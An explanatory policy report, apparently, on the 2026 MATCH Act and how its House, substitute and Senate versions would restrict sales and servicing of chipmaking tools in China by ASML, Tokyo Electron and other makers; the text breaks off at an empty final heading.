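# Impact of the MATCH Act on ASML, Nikon and other chip equipment makers

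## The machines, their makers and the export rules before 2026

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a US bill that Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced in the House on 2 April 2026. In its original form, it would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China and press US allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to do the same. *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the bill aims to put firms such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan under the tougher restrictions their American rivals already face. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026. Its cost to each company depends on what the company's machines do, how it earns money from them, and how much the older rules already forbid.

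### How a fab makes a chip, and who sells it the tools

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It builds each chip in layers, and most layers need much the same steps. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. A coating machine covers the film with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern. The light changes the resist where it lands, so a developing bath can wash part of the resist away. An etching machine removes film where no resist covers it, which leaves the pattern in the film. Cleaning machines remove the debris, and inspection machines look for defects and check whether the new layer lines up with the ones beneath.

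*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA hold 80–85% of the market for this equipment. ASML has about 83% of lithography. Its competitors there, Nikon and Canon of Japan, mostly sell machines for making older kinds of chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the main rivals in etching and deposition, and Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that coat and develop resist. KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. The smaller Japanese suppliers listed by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, include Hitachi High-Tech in etching, Screen in cleaning and Advantest in chip testing, as well as Kokusai Electric and Ulvac.

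A Chinese fab that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam can often buy one from Tokyo Electron, so a US ban on its own may move the order to Japan. No major American company makes advanced lithography machines, so Washington has to work through the Dutch and the Japanese to restrict their sale.

### Why immersion DUV matters so much to China

The finest detail that a scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens. Export rules estimate it with a short formula:

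resolution = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. K stands for how hard the fab pushes the process, and the Dutch rules fix it at 0.25. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners put a film of water between lens and wafer, which lifts that ceiling. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners, which only ASML makes, use light of a far shorter wavelength instead. With typical values for each kind of scanner, the formula gives:

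| Type of scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Resolution at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | about 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |

ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. The first Trump administration began working with the Dutch government to block such sales in 2018, according to the Center for a New American Security's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). Immersion DUV is therefore the most advanced lithography that a Chinese fab can buy. The House committee found that in 2024 ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China.

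A fab can also use an immersion scanner to print finer patterns than the table shows, by patterning the same layer more than once. In the simplest version, engineers split a dense pattern of lines between two masks. They print and etch every second line, coat the wafer again, then print and etch the missing lines in the gaps. Another version needs only one exposure. The fab prints a set of lines, deposits a film over them, and etches until film remains only on the side walls. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. This doubles the number of lines, and the fab can repeat the process to double it again.

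The extra passes take more time and machines, and they reduce the share of chips that work. Every added step can introduce a defect, and the second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the first. If each added step spoiled 2% of the chips, to take an illustrative figure, ten such steps would leave about 82% of them working (0.98 to the tenth power). Repeated patterning also needs more deposition, etching and inspection per layer, so a fab that lacks EUV depends more on those tools too.

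Most chipmakers would find this uneconomic. The research firm Capstone argues in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, can better absorb the higher costs and lower yields because the state backs it. The firm adds that China does not need to match the best foreign chips if it can make large volumes of adequate ones. The dispute over an older generation of scanner therefore also concerns AI chips.

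### Two ways to earn money from one machine

A toolmaker earns money from selling new machines and then, for years afterwards, from service, spare parts and upgrades on machines that customers already own. This later income, called installed-base revenue, brought ASML €2.762 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of its €9.326 billion total revenue, according to figures in TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

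ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, carry out preventive maintenance and replace worn parts, as the newsletter ChinaTalk describes in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls*. In a DUV scanner, the parts that need replacing include the laser that produces its light.

Export controls affect the two streams differently. A ban on sales stops the first but not the second, because the machines already in China still need parts and engineers. A ban on servicing applies even to machines that the toolmaker delivered years ago in compliance with the rules of the time.

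### How Washington reaches a machine built abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. An exporter must obtain a licence from BIS before shipping a controlled item. BIS may review applications case by case or with a presumption of denial, which means that the applicant should expect a refusal.

Some licence requirements depend on the item and the destination country, while others depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk, and suppliers need a licence to send them items under US control. BIS can still approve sales to listed companies. It put SMIC on the list in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy, and the House committee found that BIS kept granting licences for chipmaking equipment.

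US export rules can apply to a scanner built in Veldhoven, ASML's home town, because they also cover some foreign-made goods. They do this in two main ways. One is the de minimis threshold, the share of controlled US content above which a foreign-made product falls under US rules. For goods bound for China, the threshold is normally 25%. For example, a hypothetical $40 million Dutch machine with $8 million of controlled American parts has a US share of 20% and stays below the threshold. With $12 million of such parts, the share is 30%, and shipping the machine to China may need an American licence.

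The Foreign Direct Product Rule does not depend on any such percentage. It covers certain foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology, software or equipment. There are several such rules, each for a particular combination of product, destination and buyer. The US link can be indirect, because a Dutch or Japanese machine contains chips, and the fab that made them almost certainly used at least one American tool. BIS set out this reasoning in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and told exporters to treat even one chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. Since all modern chipmaking tools contain chips, the rule could reach nearly all of them unless BIS exempts them.

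### The controls of 2022 to 2025

The modern controls on chipmaking equipment date from 7 October 2022, when BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). These rules drew a line around advanced-node chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2022) summarised the thresholds:

- logic chips, the kind that compute, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors;
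- NAND flash memory, which stores data, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less.

The "16/14-nanometre" label refers to a generation of technology and only roughly corresponds to any physical dimension. In 2023, BIS added more types of equipment to its export controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

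The allies followed in 2023, after a three-way agreement with Washington. Japan's trade ministry issued its rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment, most of them for steps other than lithography. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but the procedure is simpler for 42 countries and territories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*.

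The Dutch rules, published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, came into force on 1 September 2023. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) requires a licence to export certain deposition machines and any DUV scanner that can print details of 45 nanometres or less with an overlay error of no more than 1.50 nanometres. The 45-nanometre limit falls between the dry and immersion machines in the table above. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner places a new pattern on top of an existing one, and repeated patterning depends on it.

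That second test left out ASML's older immersion models. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to scanners with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometres. It explained in the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) that these machines could also help to make advanced chips with military uses. The ministry expected only nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for permission to ship two of the models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. US rules had covered these two scanners directly but stopped applying once Dutch controls covered them. The Government of the Netherlands announced a second extension in *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025),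 adding a limited set of technologies for other production steps.

The last large US update before the bill came on 2 December 2024, when BIS created two Foreign Direct Product Rules. One covers specified advanced tools shipped to China from anywhere in the world. The other covers more equipment but applies only to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their role in advanced chipmaking. For the same tools, BIS cut the de minimis threshold to zero where the machine contains a US-origin chip. It also redefined the DRAM threshold by memory density and cell size, because chipmakers had found ways to pack in more memory without crossing the old 18-nanometre line.

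This could have put every foreign toolmaker under US law, but BIS largely exempted exports from a list of allied countries, reasoning that their governments could control the equipment themselves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that the exemption was a mistake. McGuire (2025) argued in *Protecting the Foundation* that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched US controls on advanced Chinese fabs, and that Washington should suspend their exemptions until they did.

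### Who may service a machine in China

US and allied export rules differ most on machines already installed in fabs. According to ChinaTalk, US rules prohibit Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so. The regulations broadly support this account, though both parts of it need some qualification.

Two US rules work together. The first, BIS's end-use rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, such as a spare part for a Lam etching machine, that the exporter knows will help to make chips at an advanced-node fab in China. The second, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, covers items outside US jurisdiction.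 US persons, including American companies, need a licence to install, maintain or repair these items at a Chinese-owned advanced-node fab. Under both rules, applications that would help a Chinese-owned fab normally face a presumption of denial.

The American restriction is a licence requirement that depends on what the fab makes, and BIS will normally refuse the licence. US firms can still service machines in Chinese fabs that produce only older chips, provided that no Entity List restriction applies. BIS can also review an application case by case where the rules do not cover an equivalent foreign item. The second rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies from friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore do work in a Chinese fab that Applied Materials, as a company, cannot.

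Dutch law, by contrast, requires a licence to export listed machines, and the special parts, software and technology that go with them, to any country outside the EU. In answers to parliament in October 2024, the then trade minister, Reinette Klever, wrote that servicing is controlled to the extent that it involves exporting those items, but that a licence requirement does not mean that the government stops granting licences (Klever, 2024). Officials judge each application on the goods, the stated use and the user. In separate answers on the same day, Klever declined to discuss individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell how many requests for spare parts the government turns down.

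The evidence on Japan comes mainly from analysts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), a think-tank article in favour of the bill, says that Japan requires a licence but, unlike the United States, does not presume that applications will be denied. It also says that Japanese and Dutch firms can still provide services, including maintenance. However, Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* says that Japan's 2023 rules also cover programs designed for use with the listed machines, which a service engineer might need.

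There is also some evidence that the allies do more than their published rules require. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that both governments have taken significant and often discreet steps to keep toolmakers from supplying and serving advanced Chinese fabs. They give no details, and a strict informal ban is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's account of engineers working in those fabs. "Largely may" is a fair description of the allied position, as long as it is understood to include a licence requirement for the most important parts.

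American critics say the difference in export rules hurts US toolmakers commercially as well as leaving a security gap. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told Congress that US controls largely forbid exports of American tools to Chinese firms, while Tokyo Electron may sell functionally identical ones. Ball (2025) said foreign competitors' sales to China had jumped as a result. The House committee similarly concluded from the toolmakers' own data that non-US firms had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on American firms.

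The bill would close the gap by bringing the allies up to the American standard. Klever's successor, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, described the effect to the Dutch parliament on 15 June 2026, based on the drafts then before Congress. Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that toolmakers could need a licence for maintenance itself at certain customers, even on machines they had already delivered, and that applications would be refused by default.

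## What the bill would ban, and how its text changed

BIS has not substantively changed its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. ChinaTalk describes the second Trump administration as reluctant to tighten them and sometimes inclined to loosen them. Under the MATCH Act, Congress would write the next round of controls itself. Baumgartner introduced the bill with five Republican and five Democratic co-sponsors. The first version of its text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026).

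The bill has two independent mechanisms, according to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware. One would keep certain machines out of China, whoever the buyer is, and the other would block almost everything from going to certain Chinese companies and fabs.

### Machines no Chinese buyer could have

The bill's first mechanism is a country-wide control on "covered equipment", meant to withhold from China what it cannot yet make for itself. A machine or component is covered if US agencies find that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but only China has a chip industry large enough for the clause to matter much.

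The agencies would not start from a blank sheet, because the bill sets a minimum list:

- equipment, materials and software that already need a licence for any destination in a country of concern;
- all immersion DUV scanners, and all tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and through-silicon vias;
- everything in three categories of the US control list, numbered 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless the agencies rule an item out.

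Through-silicon vias are vertical wires that run through chips, allowing manufacturers to stack memory chips and connect them. Cryogenic etching helps cut the deep, narrow holes in NAND flash memory at very low temperatures. Manufacturers use cobalt for some of the finest wiring.

The bill would cover the tools it names "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It would therefore cover immersion scanners with an overlay error above 2.40 nanometres, which the Dutch rules still leave out. It does not list dry DUV scanners by name.

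Exporters would need a licence to ship, transfer or service covered equipment anywhere in China, and applications would face a policy of denial. This is stricter than the presumption of denial in most current US rules, which an applicant can try to overcome.

The main exception is for foreign-owned fabs. Suppliers could keep exporting to a fab in China if it existed on the day the bill became law and was still owned and run by a company based outside the countries of concern. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an and TSMC's fab in Nanjing seem likely to benefit. Foreign-owned fabs built in China after that date would not be exempt, and a fab that passed to a Chinese owner would lose its exemption. The bill exempts "exports" to these fabs, but the definition it qualifies also covers servicing, so it is unclear whether servicing would be exempt too.

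### Companies that could buy almost nothing

The second mechanism applies to covered facilities, and a site can become one in two ways. It may make advanced-node chips in a country of concern, in which case the exception for existing foreign-owned fabs applies again. Or it may have the wrong owner. The bill covers any site that belongs to, has ever belonged to, or manufactures at the direction of:

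- SMIC;
- ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM;
- Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes NAND flash;
- Huawei;
- Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker;
- any Chinese producer or developer of chipmaking equipment.

The ban would apply to these owners' sites whatever the fab makes, whereas the present US rules on servicing depend on what it makes. An SMIC plant making decades-old types of chip would face the same ban as its most advanced one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, the sponsors' reason is that these companies could buy equipment for an older fab and later move it to an advanced one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) notes that Hua Hong and CXMT would face such restrictions for the first time.

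The ownership test extends to subsidiaries, affiliates and partners, including companies with a joint venture, a joint research agreement or a technology transfer deal. It has no geographical limit and no exception for foreign-owned fabs. On a literal reading, if a European chipmaker had one joint venture with Hua Hong, its own fabs in Europe could count as covered facilities. Congress is unlikely to have intended this, and the later House draft dropped the language.

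Covered facilities would lose access to far more than the tools on the country-wide list. The ban would apply to every "applicable item", meaning anything that is or can be made subject to US export rules, including dry DUV scanners, ordinary cleaning machines, pumps and spare parts.

### Zero American content, and a very long list of services

The definition of an applicable item also removes the de minimis threshold by including any foreign-made product with more than zero per cent of controlled US content. The hypothetical $40 million Dutch machine described earlier stays below today's threshold with $8 million of controlled American parts, but the bill's definition would cover it if it contained any such parts.

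A toolmaker could not avoid the restrictions by replacing its American suppliers either, because the definition also covers any product containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology, software or equipment. The BIS rules of December 2024 use the same reasoning, but the bill would apply it to far more tools and buyers, and would override the exemption for any ally that did not align its export controls with those of the US.

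The definition of servicing covers nearly everything a toolmaker does for a customer after the sale. It includes:

- installing, calibrating, testing, repairing and refurbishing machines;
- diagnosing faults and updating software or firmware;
- training staff and adjusting the customer's process;
- passing on good maintenance practice.

Servicing includes remote work as well as work on site. An engineer in Veldhoven who talks a Chinese technician through a fault by video call would be servicing the machine. All versions of the bill share this definition, but they differ in how the US government should treat requests for permission.

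### The timetable, and what happens to an ally that refuses

Talks with the allies start the day the bill becomes law. The Commerce and State Departments must give Congress a list of covered equipment and facilities within 60 days and brief it on the talks within 90 days.

By day 150, the agencies must issue rules that apply the full restrictions to American-made equipment and to covered facilities in China. By then, they must also either certify that all the allied supplier countries have adopted equivalent controls or name those that have not. For the countries they name, they must then write rules that bring the equipment under US jurisdiction. The bill sets no separate deadline for those rules, so they could come after day 150.

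The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Secretaries agree and the agencies certify that an allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, and a full extension would move it to 28 August.

The text gives the agencies two ways to control a foreign machine. They can claim authority over the machine itself through an expanded Foreign Direct Product Rule. Or they can restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components, for example by letting a US supplier sell a part only for machines that will not go to China. The second method is easier to enforce because the component starts out in the United States.

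An ally could get out of the US controls by adopting its own. If the US government found that the ally had later weakened those controls, it would have to reimpose the US ones within 60 days of the finding. Companies would have little chance of blocking these measures in a US court, because the bill applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control rules from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and judicial review.

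### Is it permanent?

The House bill's restrictions would expire five years after it becomes law. If it were signed in December 2026, they would end in December 2031.

Toolmakers cannot count on the controls ending when the Act expires. The expiry clause ends the Act and its order to BIS to keep the controls in place, but it does not repeal the regulations BIS would have written by then. BIS could keep those regulations under its own authority from the 2018 law, and a future administration could probably leave them in place by doing nothing. The clause also preserves any legal obligation or proceeding that began before the expiry date.

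The word "permanent" fits the Senate's bill better, because that bill has no expiry clause.

### The House softens its text

The sponsors began to scale the bill back within weeks. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-April, while the bill was still in committee, an amendment had removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. It judged the core of the bill intact. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) then rewrote the full text.

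The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up this substitute on 22 April and approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) calls that day's session the largest export-control session of its kind in the history of Congress. Its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) shows that only two of the 21 other measures that day drew more votes against. The committee adopted a further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote, so the approved text differs in some way from the substitute described here.

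For toolmakers with many machines already in China, the biggest change concerns servicing. The first version required a licence for servicing, which the government had to refuse. The substitute still requires a licence but sets no policy for deciding on applications, so BIS could lawfully approve or refuse routine maintenance at a covered facility.

Two details make this concession smaller than it seems. The first is an ambiguous reporting clause, which requires the agencies to certify every year that the US and its allies review servicing licences "under the same standard". This may only mean that all the governments apply the same test. But the clause directly follows one that sets a presumption of denial for exports, so a strict official could argue that the same presumption applies to servicing.

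The substitute still bans exporting any applicable item to a covered facility, and shipping a spare part to China counts as an export. A toolmaker could therefore get permission to send an engineer but not the replacement laser the engineer was meant to fit. Service contracts usually involve both, so licensing service work instead of banning it might save much less installed-base revenue than the change suggests. The amount saved would depend on how BIS handled the two kinds of application together.

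The substitute also narrows the list of buyers. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, though their fabs would still be covered if they made advanced-node chips, and it drops the language about past ownership, joint ventures and research partners. SMIC, YMTC and CXMT remain, but only if US end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026. That condition could matter for CXMT because CNAS described the original bill as restricting it for the first time. Sites belonging to Chinese toolmakers stay on the list whatever they produce.

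The substitute narrows the equipment list in some ways and tightens it in others. It drops the named ban on through-silicon via, cryogenic etching and cobalt tools, along with most of category 3B993. It keeps only that category's entry for scanners, minus one condition. That condition appears to be the overlay test, in which case the substitute still covers every immersion scanner, though less obviously. The substitute also makes categories 3B001 and 3B002 a fixed minimum, whereas the first version let the agencies remove individual items from them.

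Components also get more attention. The agencies must consider whether to control parts such as light sources, lasers, optics, radio-frequency power generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. If they leave out a part they considered, they must explain why and certify that the government has no contrary information. This matters to companies that sell subsystems and to the Chinese toolmakers that buy them.

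Allies would get 240 days instead of 150, and a waiver could add up to 60 more. Once US controls applied, BIS would have to write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers, explaining their legal obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

The substitute also adds a clause for American companies, under which nothing in the Act directs the government to impose controls that the allies do not match in practice. This addresses the complaint that US rules send Chinese orders to Tokyo Electron. The clause is hard to reconcile with another, which requires new rules for American-made equipment by day 240 whether or not the allies have acted. A US toolmaker could cite the new clause to argue for delaying those rules.

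### The Senate bill is stricter

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the companion bill in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, is a co-sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is dated 13 April, although Broadband Breakfast says it was introduced on 8 April.

The Senate bill closely resembles the first House version. It has the same 150-day deadline, 90-day waiver and policy of denial for exports and servicing. It names Huawei and Hua Hong, along with their partners, and covers all immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, cobalt and through-silicon via tools.

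It is more precise about when China can make a tool for itself. Chinese suppliers must be able to meet 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere must also consider the Chinese tool at least as good as the market leader's, taking cost, speed, reliability and precision into account. If Chinese fabs wanted 100 machines a year and Chinese toolmakers could supply 80, the volume test would be met, but export controls would still apply to the machine if a chipmaker such as TSMC preferred the market leader's model. The tools that the bill names would stay controlled whatever the result of these tests.

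The Senate bill treats each ally separately, so Japan could escape US controls by aligning its own with them, even if the Netherlands did not. Before extending its rules to a country, the US government must certify that it has exhausted diplomacy with that country and that more delay would harm national security. The bill also describes a negotiated agreement, with positive incentives, as the most sustainable route.

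The Senate's waiver could hurt American toolmakers because it postpones only the decision about allies. Rules for American-made equipment would still be due on day 150, so Applied Materials, Lam and KLA could spend up to 90 days under restrictions that Tokyo Electron would not yet face. In the first House version, the waiver appears to postpone both the decision and the rules.

| | House bill, 2 April | House substitute, 22 April | Senate bill, April |
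|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies identify equipment and facilities | day 60 | day 90 | day 60 |
| Congress hears about talks with allies | day 90 | day 120 | day 90 |
| Allies must have aligned | day 150 | day 240 | day 150 |
| Same deadline with the full waiver | day 240 | day 300 | day 240 |
| Licences to export | policy of denial | presumption of denial | policy of denial |
| Licences to service | policy of denial | no stated policy | policy of denial |
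| Expiry | after five years | after five years | none |

### Into the defence bill

Both chambers had a MATCH Act text ready for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so sponsors try to attach other measures to it, including export control bills, which can wait a long time for a vote of their own.

In the House, Baumgartner offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted on 16 June. It follows the substitute closely, with the same 240-day period, 60-day waiver, licensing rules and five-year expiry. The differences mostly favour the allies. The U.S. government would have to consult them when drawing up the equipment list, and it could keep its certifications and reports to Congress confidential. Confidentiality would spare an allied government some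 embarrassment at home but make it harder for investors to learn which tools and fabs the rules covered.

The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill very probably did not include the MATCH Act. In the alphabetical list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the entry under Baumgartner's name is for $5 million of research on materials for munitions. A letter to House leaders is better evidence. In it, the conservative think tank American Compass and two allied groups urged them to "join your Senate colleagues" and put the measure in the final defence bill. The groups would have had little reason to ask for this if the House had already adopted the measure.

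The measure entered the package in the Senate. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the site of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the manager's amendment would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. A manager's amendment is a bundle of agreed changes that a bill's leaders propose when it reaches the floor. American Compass described the MATCH Act text in the amendment as stronger than the one the House committee had approved, which suggests that it is close to the Senate bill, with its shorter deadline and policy of denial. Beijing objected within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

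The Senate had not passed the MATCH Act, which was part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's NDAA. On 14 July, the day before the news of the manager's amendment, an attempt to open debate on the NDAA failed. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 in favour that it needed. Democrats were protesting against the Iran war and the cost of the package. By late July, the Senate had taken no further step towards bringing the NDAA to the floor.

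### Where things stood in early December

Ricketts's bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, so the committee's chair, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, had a say over whether it could be added to the NDAA. On 3 December Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, so Scott was the last senior lawmaker whose approval was needed, as Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress was expected to release the text of the defence package within days.

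The latest account is a Taiwanese news report from 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). According to the report, Congress hoped to hold the final vote before its holiday recess, and allies would have 150 days to align. It also mentions stricter licence reviews and limits on maintenance, broadly consistent with other reports that month, in which servicing would need US permission instead of being banned outright.

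If those reports are right, the compromise combines the Senate's shorter deadline with the House's softer treatment of servicing. But the 150-day figure may have been carried over from summaries of the original bill. The deadline, the facility list, the expiry clause and the treatment of spare parts can be confirmed only from the published text.

President Trump had not publicly endorsed the measure. According to a senior European official, cited in foreign press reports that 葉 relays, the White House answered European complaints only by saying that the measure was an initiative of Congress. Trump's silence is a smaller obstacle than it would be for a separate bill, because he could stop the MATCH Act at that stage only by vetoing the whole defence package. Congress overrode his veto of the fiscal 2021 NDAA.

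The versions put different parts of a toolmaker's income at risk:

| Clause | Versions | Toolmaker revenue affected |
|---|---|---|
| Country-wide control on immersion DUV scanners | All, though the substitute does it through control-list categories | New scanner sales to every Chinese-owned fab |
| Named ban on cryogenic etching, cobalt and through-silicon via tools | First House version and Senate bill | New sales of etching and deposition machines |
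| Category 3B993 beyond scanners | First House version and Senate bill, unless agencies exempt an item | New sales of a wider range of less advanced tools |
| Ban on all applicable items to covered facilities | All, with fewer facilities in the substitute | New sales of any tool, including dry DUV, plus spare parts and upgrades |
| Servicing with a policy of denial | First House version and Senate bill | Nearly all service income from covered facilities |
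| Servicing by licence, no stated policy | Substitute and June amendment, reportedly also the December compromise | Service income that depends on BIS approval, with parts still at risk |
| Mandatory review of key components | Substitute and June amendment | Sales of parts and subsystems, including to Chinese toolmakers |
| Exception for existing foreign-owned fabs | All | Protects sales to those fabs, and probably service income from them |

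## Bernstein's claim that China's advanced chipmaking would freeze

In April 2026, analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, called the bill stricter than earlier measures, according to AllMind's *Can the MATCH Act trap China’s semiconductor ambitions?*, an automated digest of an Investing.com article. They said it could freeze maintenance, repairs and American support for SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and that this would in effect cap China's capacity to make advanced chips.

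The five names include Huawei and Hua Hong, which the House substitute dropped, so the claim must concern the first House version or the very similar Senate bill. The digest's description of the control on immersion scanners as an absolute ban is a slight overstatement, because every version of the bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs.

A cap on capacity and a freeze on maintenance would have different results. A fab that cannot buy new scanners but can maintain its old ones stays about the same size. If it loses maintenance as well, it shrinks. The digest runs the two together and gives little of the reasoning. Spelled out, the argument depends on four premises:

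- Chinese companies cannot make immersion scanners comparable to ASML's.
- The scanners already in China need constant outside support.
- The law can cut off that support.
- Chinese fabs cannot get much more out of the scanners they have.

If all four hold, capacity stops growing and then decays.

### How much growth there is to stop

Other Bernstein research gives an idea of what China would lose under even a simple cap. In *China Semicap*, a report of 21 May, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) expected Chinese spending on fab equipment to rise from about $50 billion in 2025 to $77 billion in 2028. They raised their 2028 forecast from $61 billion mainly because memory chips were scarce and the Chinese memory makers had plenty of cash. They expected CXMT and YMTC to start up one new fab each in 2026 and two more each in 2027. They also expected spending on advanced logic, which includes AI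 chips, to rise from $19.2 billion in 2025 to $28.9 billion in 2028.

This forecast has China importing about $44 billion of equipment a year in 2027 and 2028, so it cannot include the effects of a ban. It is better read as a forecast of what would happen in China without one.

The six memory fabs would all need scanners. Under a country-wide control, their owners could use only machines they had already bought, though they may have quite a few. Lin and colleagues think the import figures include some stockpiling, since Chinese fabs order foreign machines early when they are unsure how long delivery will take. They also say that a Chinese memory maker can get a new clean room running within a year, while its foreign rivals need two or three. Production could therefore keep growing for some time after imports stopped, as fabs installed the machines they had in storage. The total stock of scanners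 would cap output, possibly well above its level on the day the bill became law.

### Chinese scanners are not ready yet

That stock is fairly small. Chiu (2026) wrote in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. The number comes from a Tom's Hardware report on China's stockpile of immersion scanners. The report counts 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre processors.

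Chinese toolmakers are trying to add to it. Chiu wrote on 29 October that China's leading chipmakers might receive a home-built immersion scanner before the end of the year, but that the new machines were not yet ready for production. A scanner that can print a good test wafer still has to print good wafers thousands of times a day, for months, with very few stoppages. So the premise about scanners held in late 2026, but it is much less certain to hold for the five years the House bill would last. CNAS, which supports the bill, made a similar point in April, saying that China still could not produce advanced chips at scale but that nobody should count on this bottleneck lasting.

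The premise is already weak for etching and deposition. ChinaTalk puts Chinese capabilities in these steps at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although the machines may be slower and Chinese companies could not immediately replace Tokyo Electron's fleets. Lin and colleagues expect Chinese suppliers to win 26% of the country's spending on fab equipment in 2026 and 43% in 2028, but they still see gaps in yield and in uptime, the share of time a machine is available for work.

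These advances do not make up for a fab's shortage of scanners, because every patterned layer has to go through lithography and wafers would queue there. Bernstein's claim is essentially about immersion scanners.

### What keeps a scanner running

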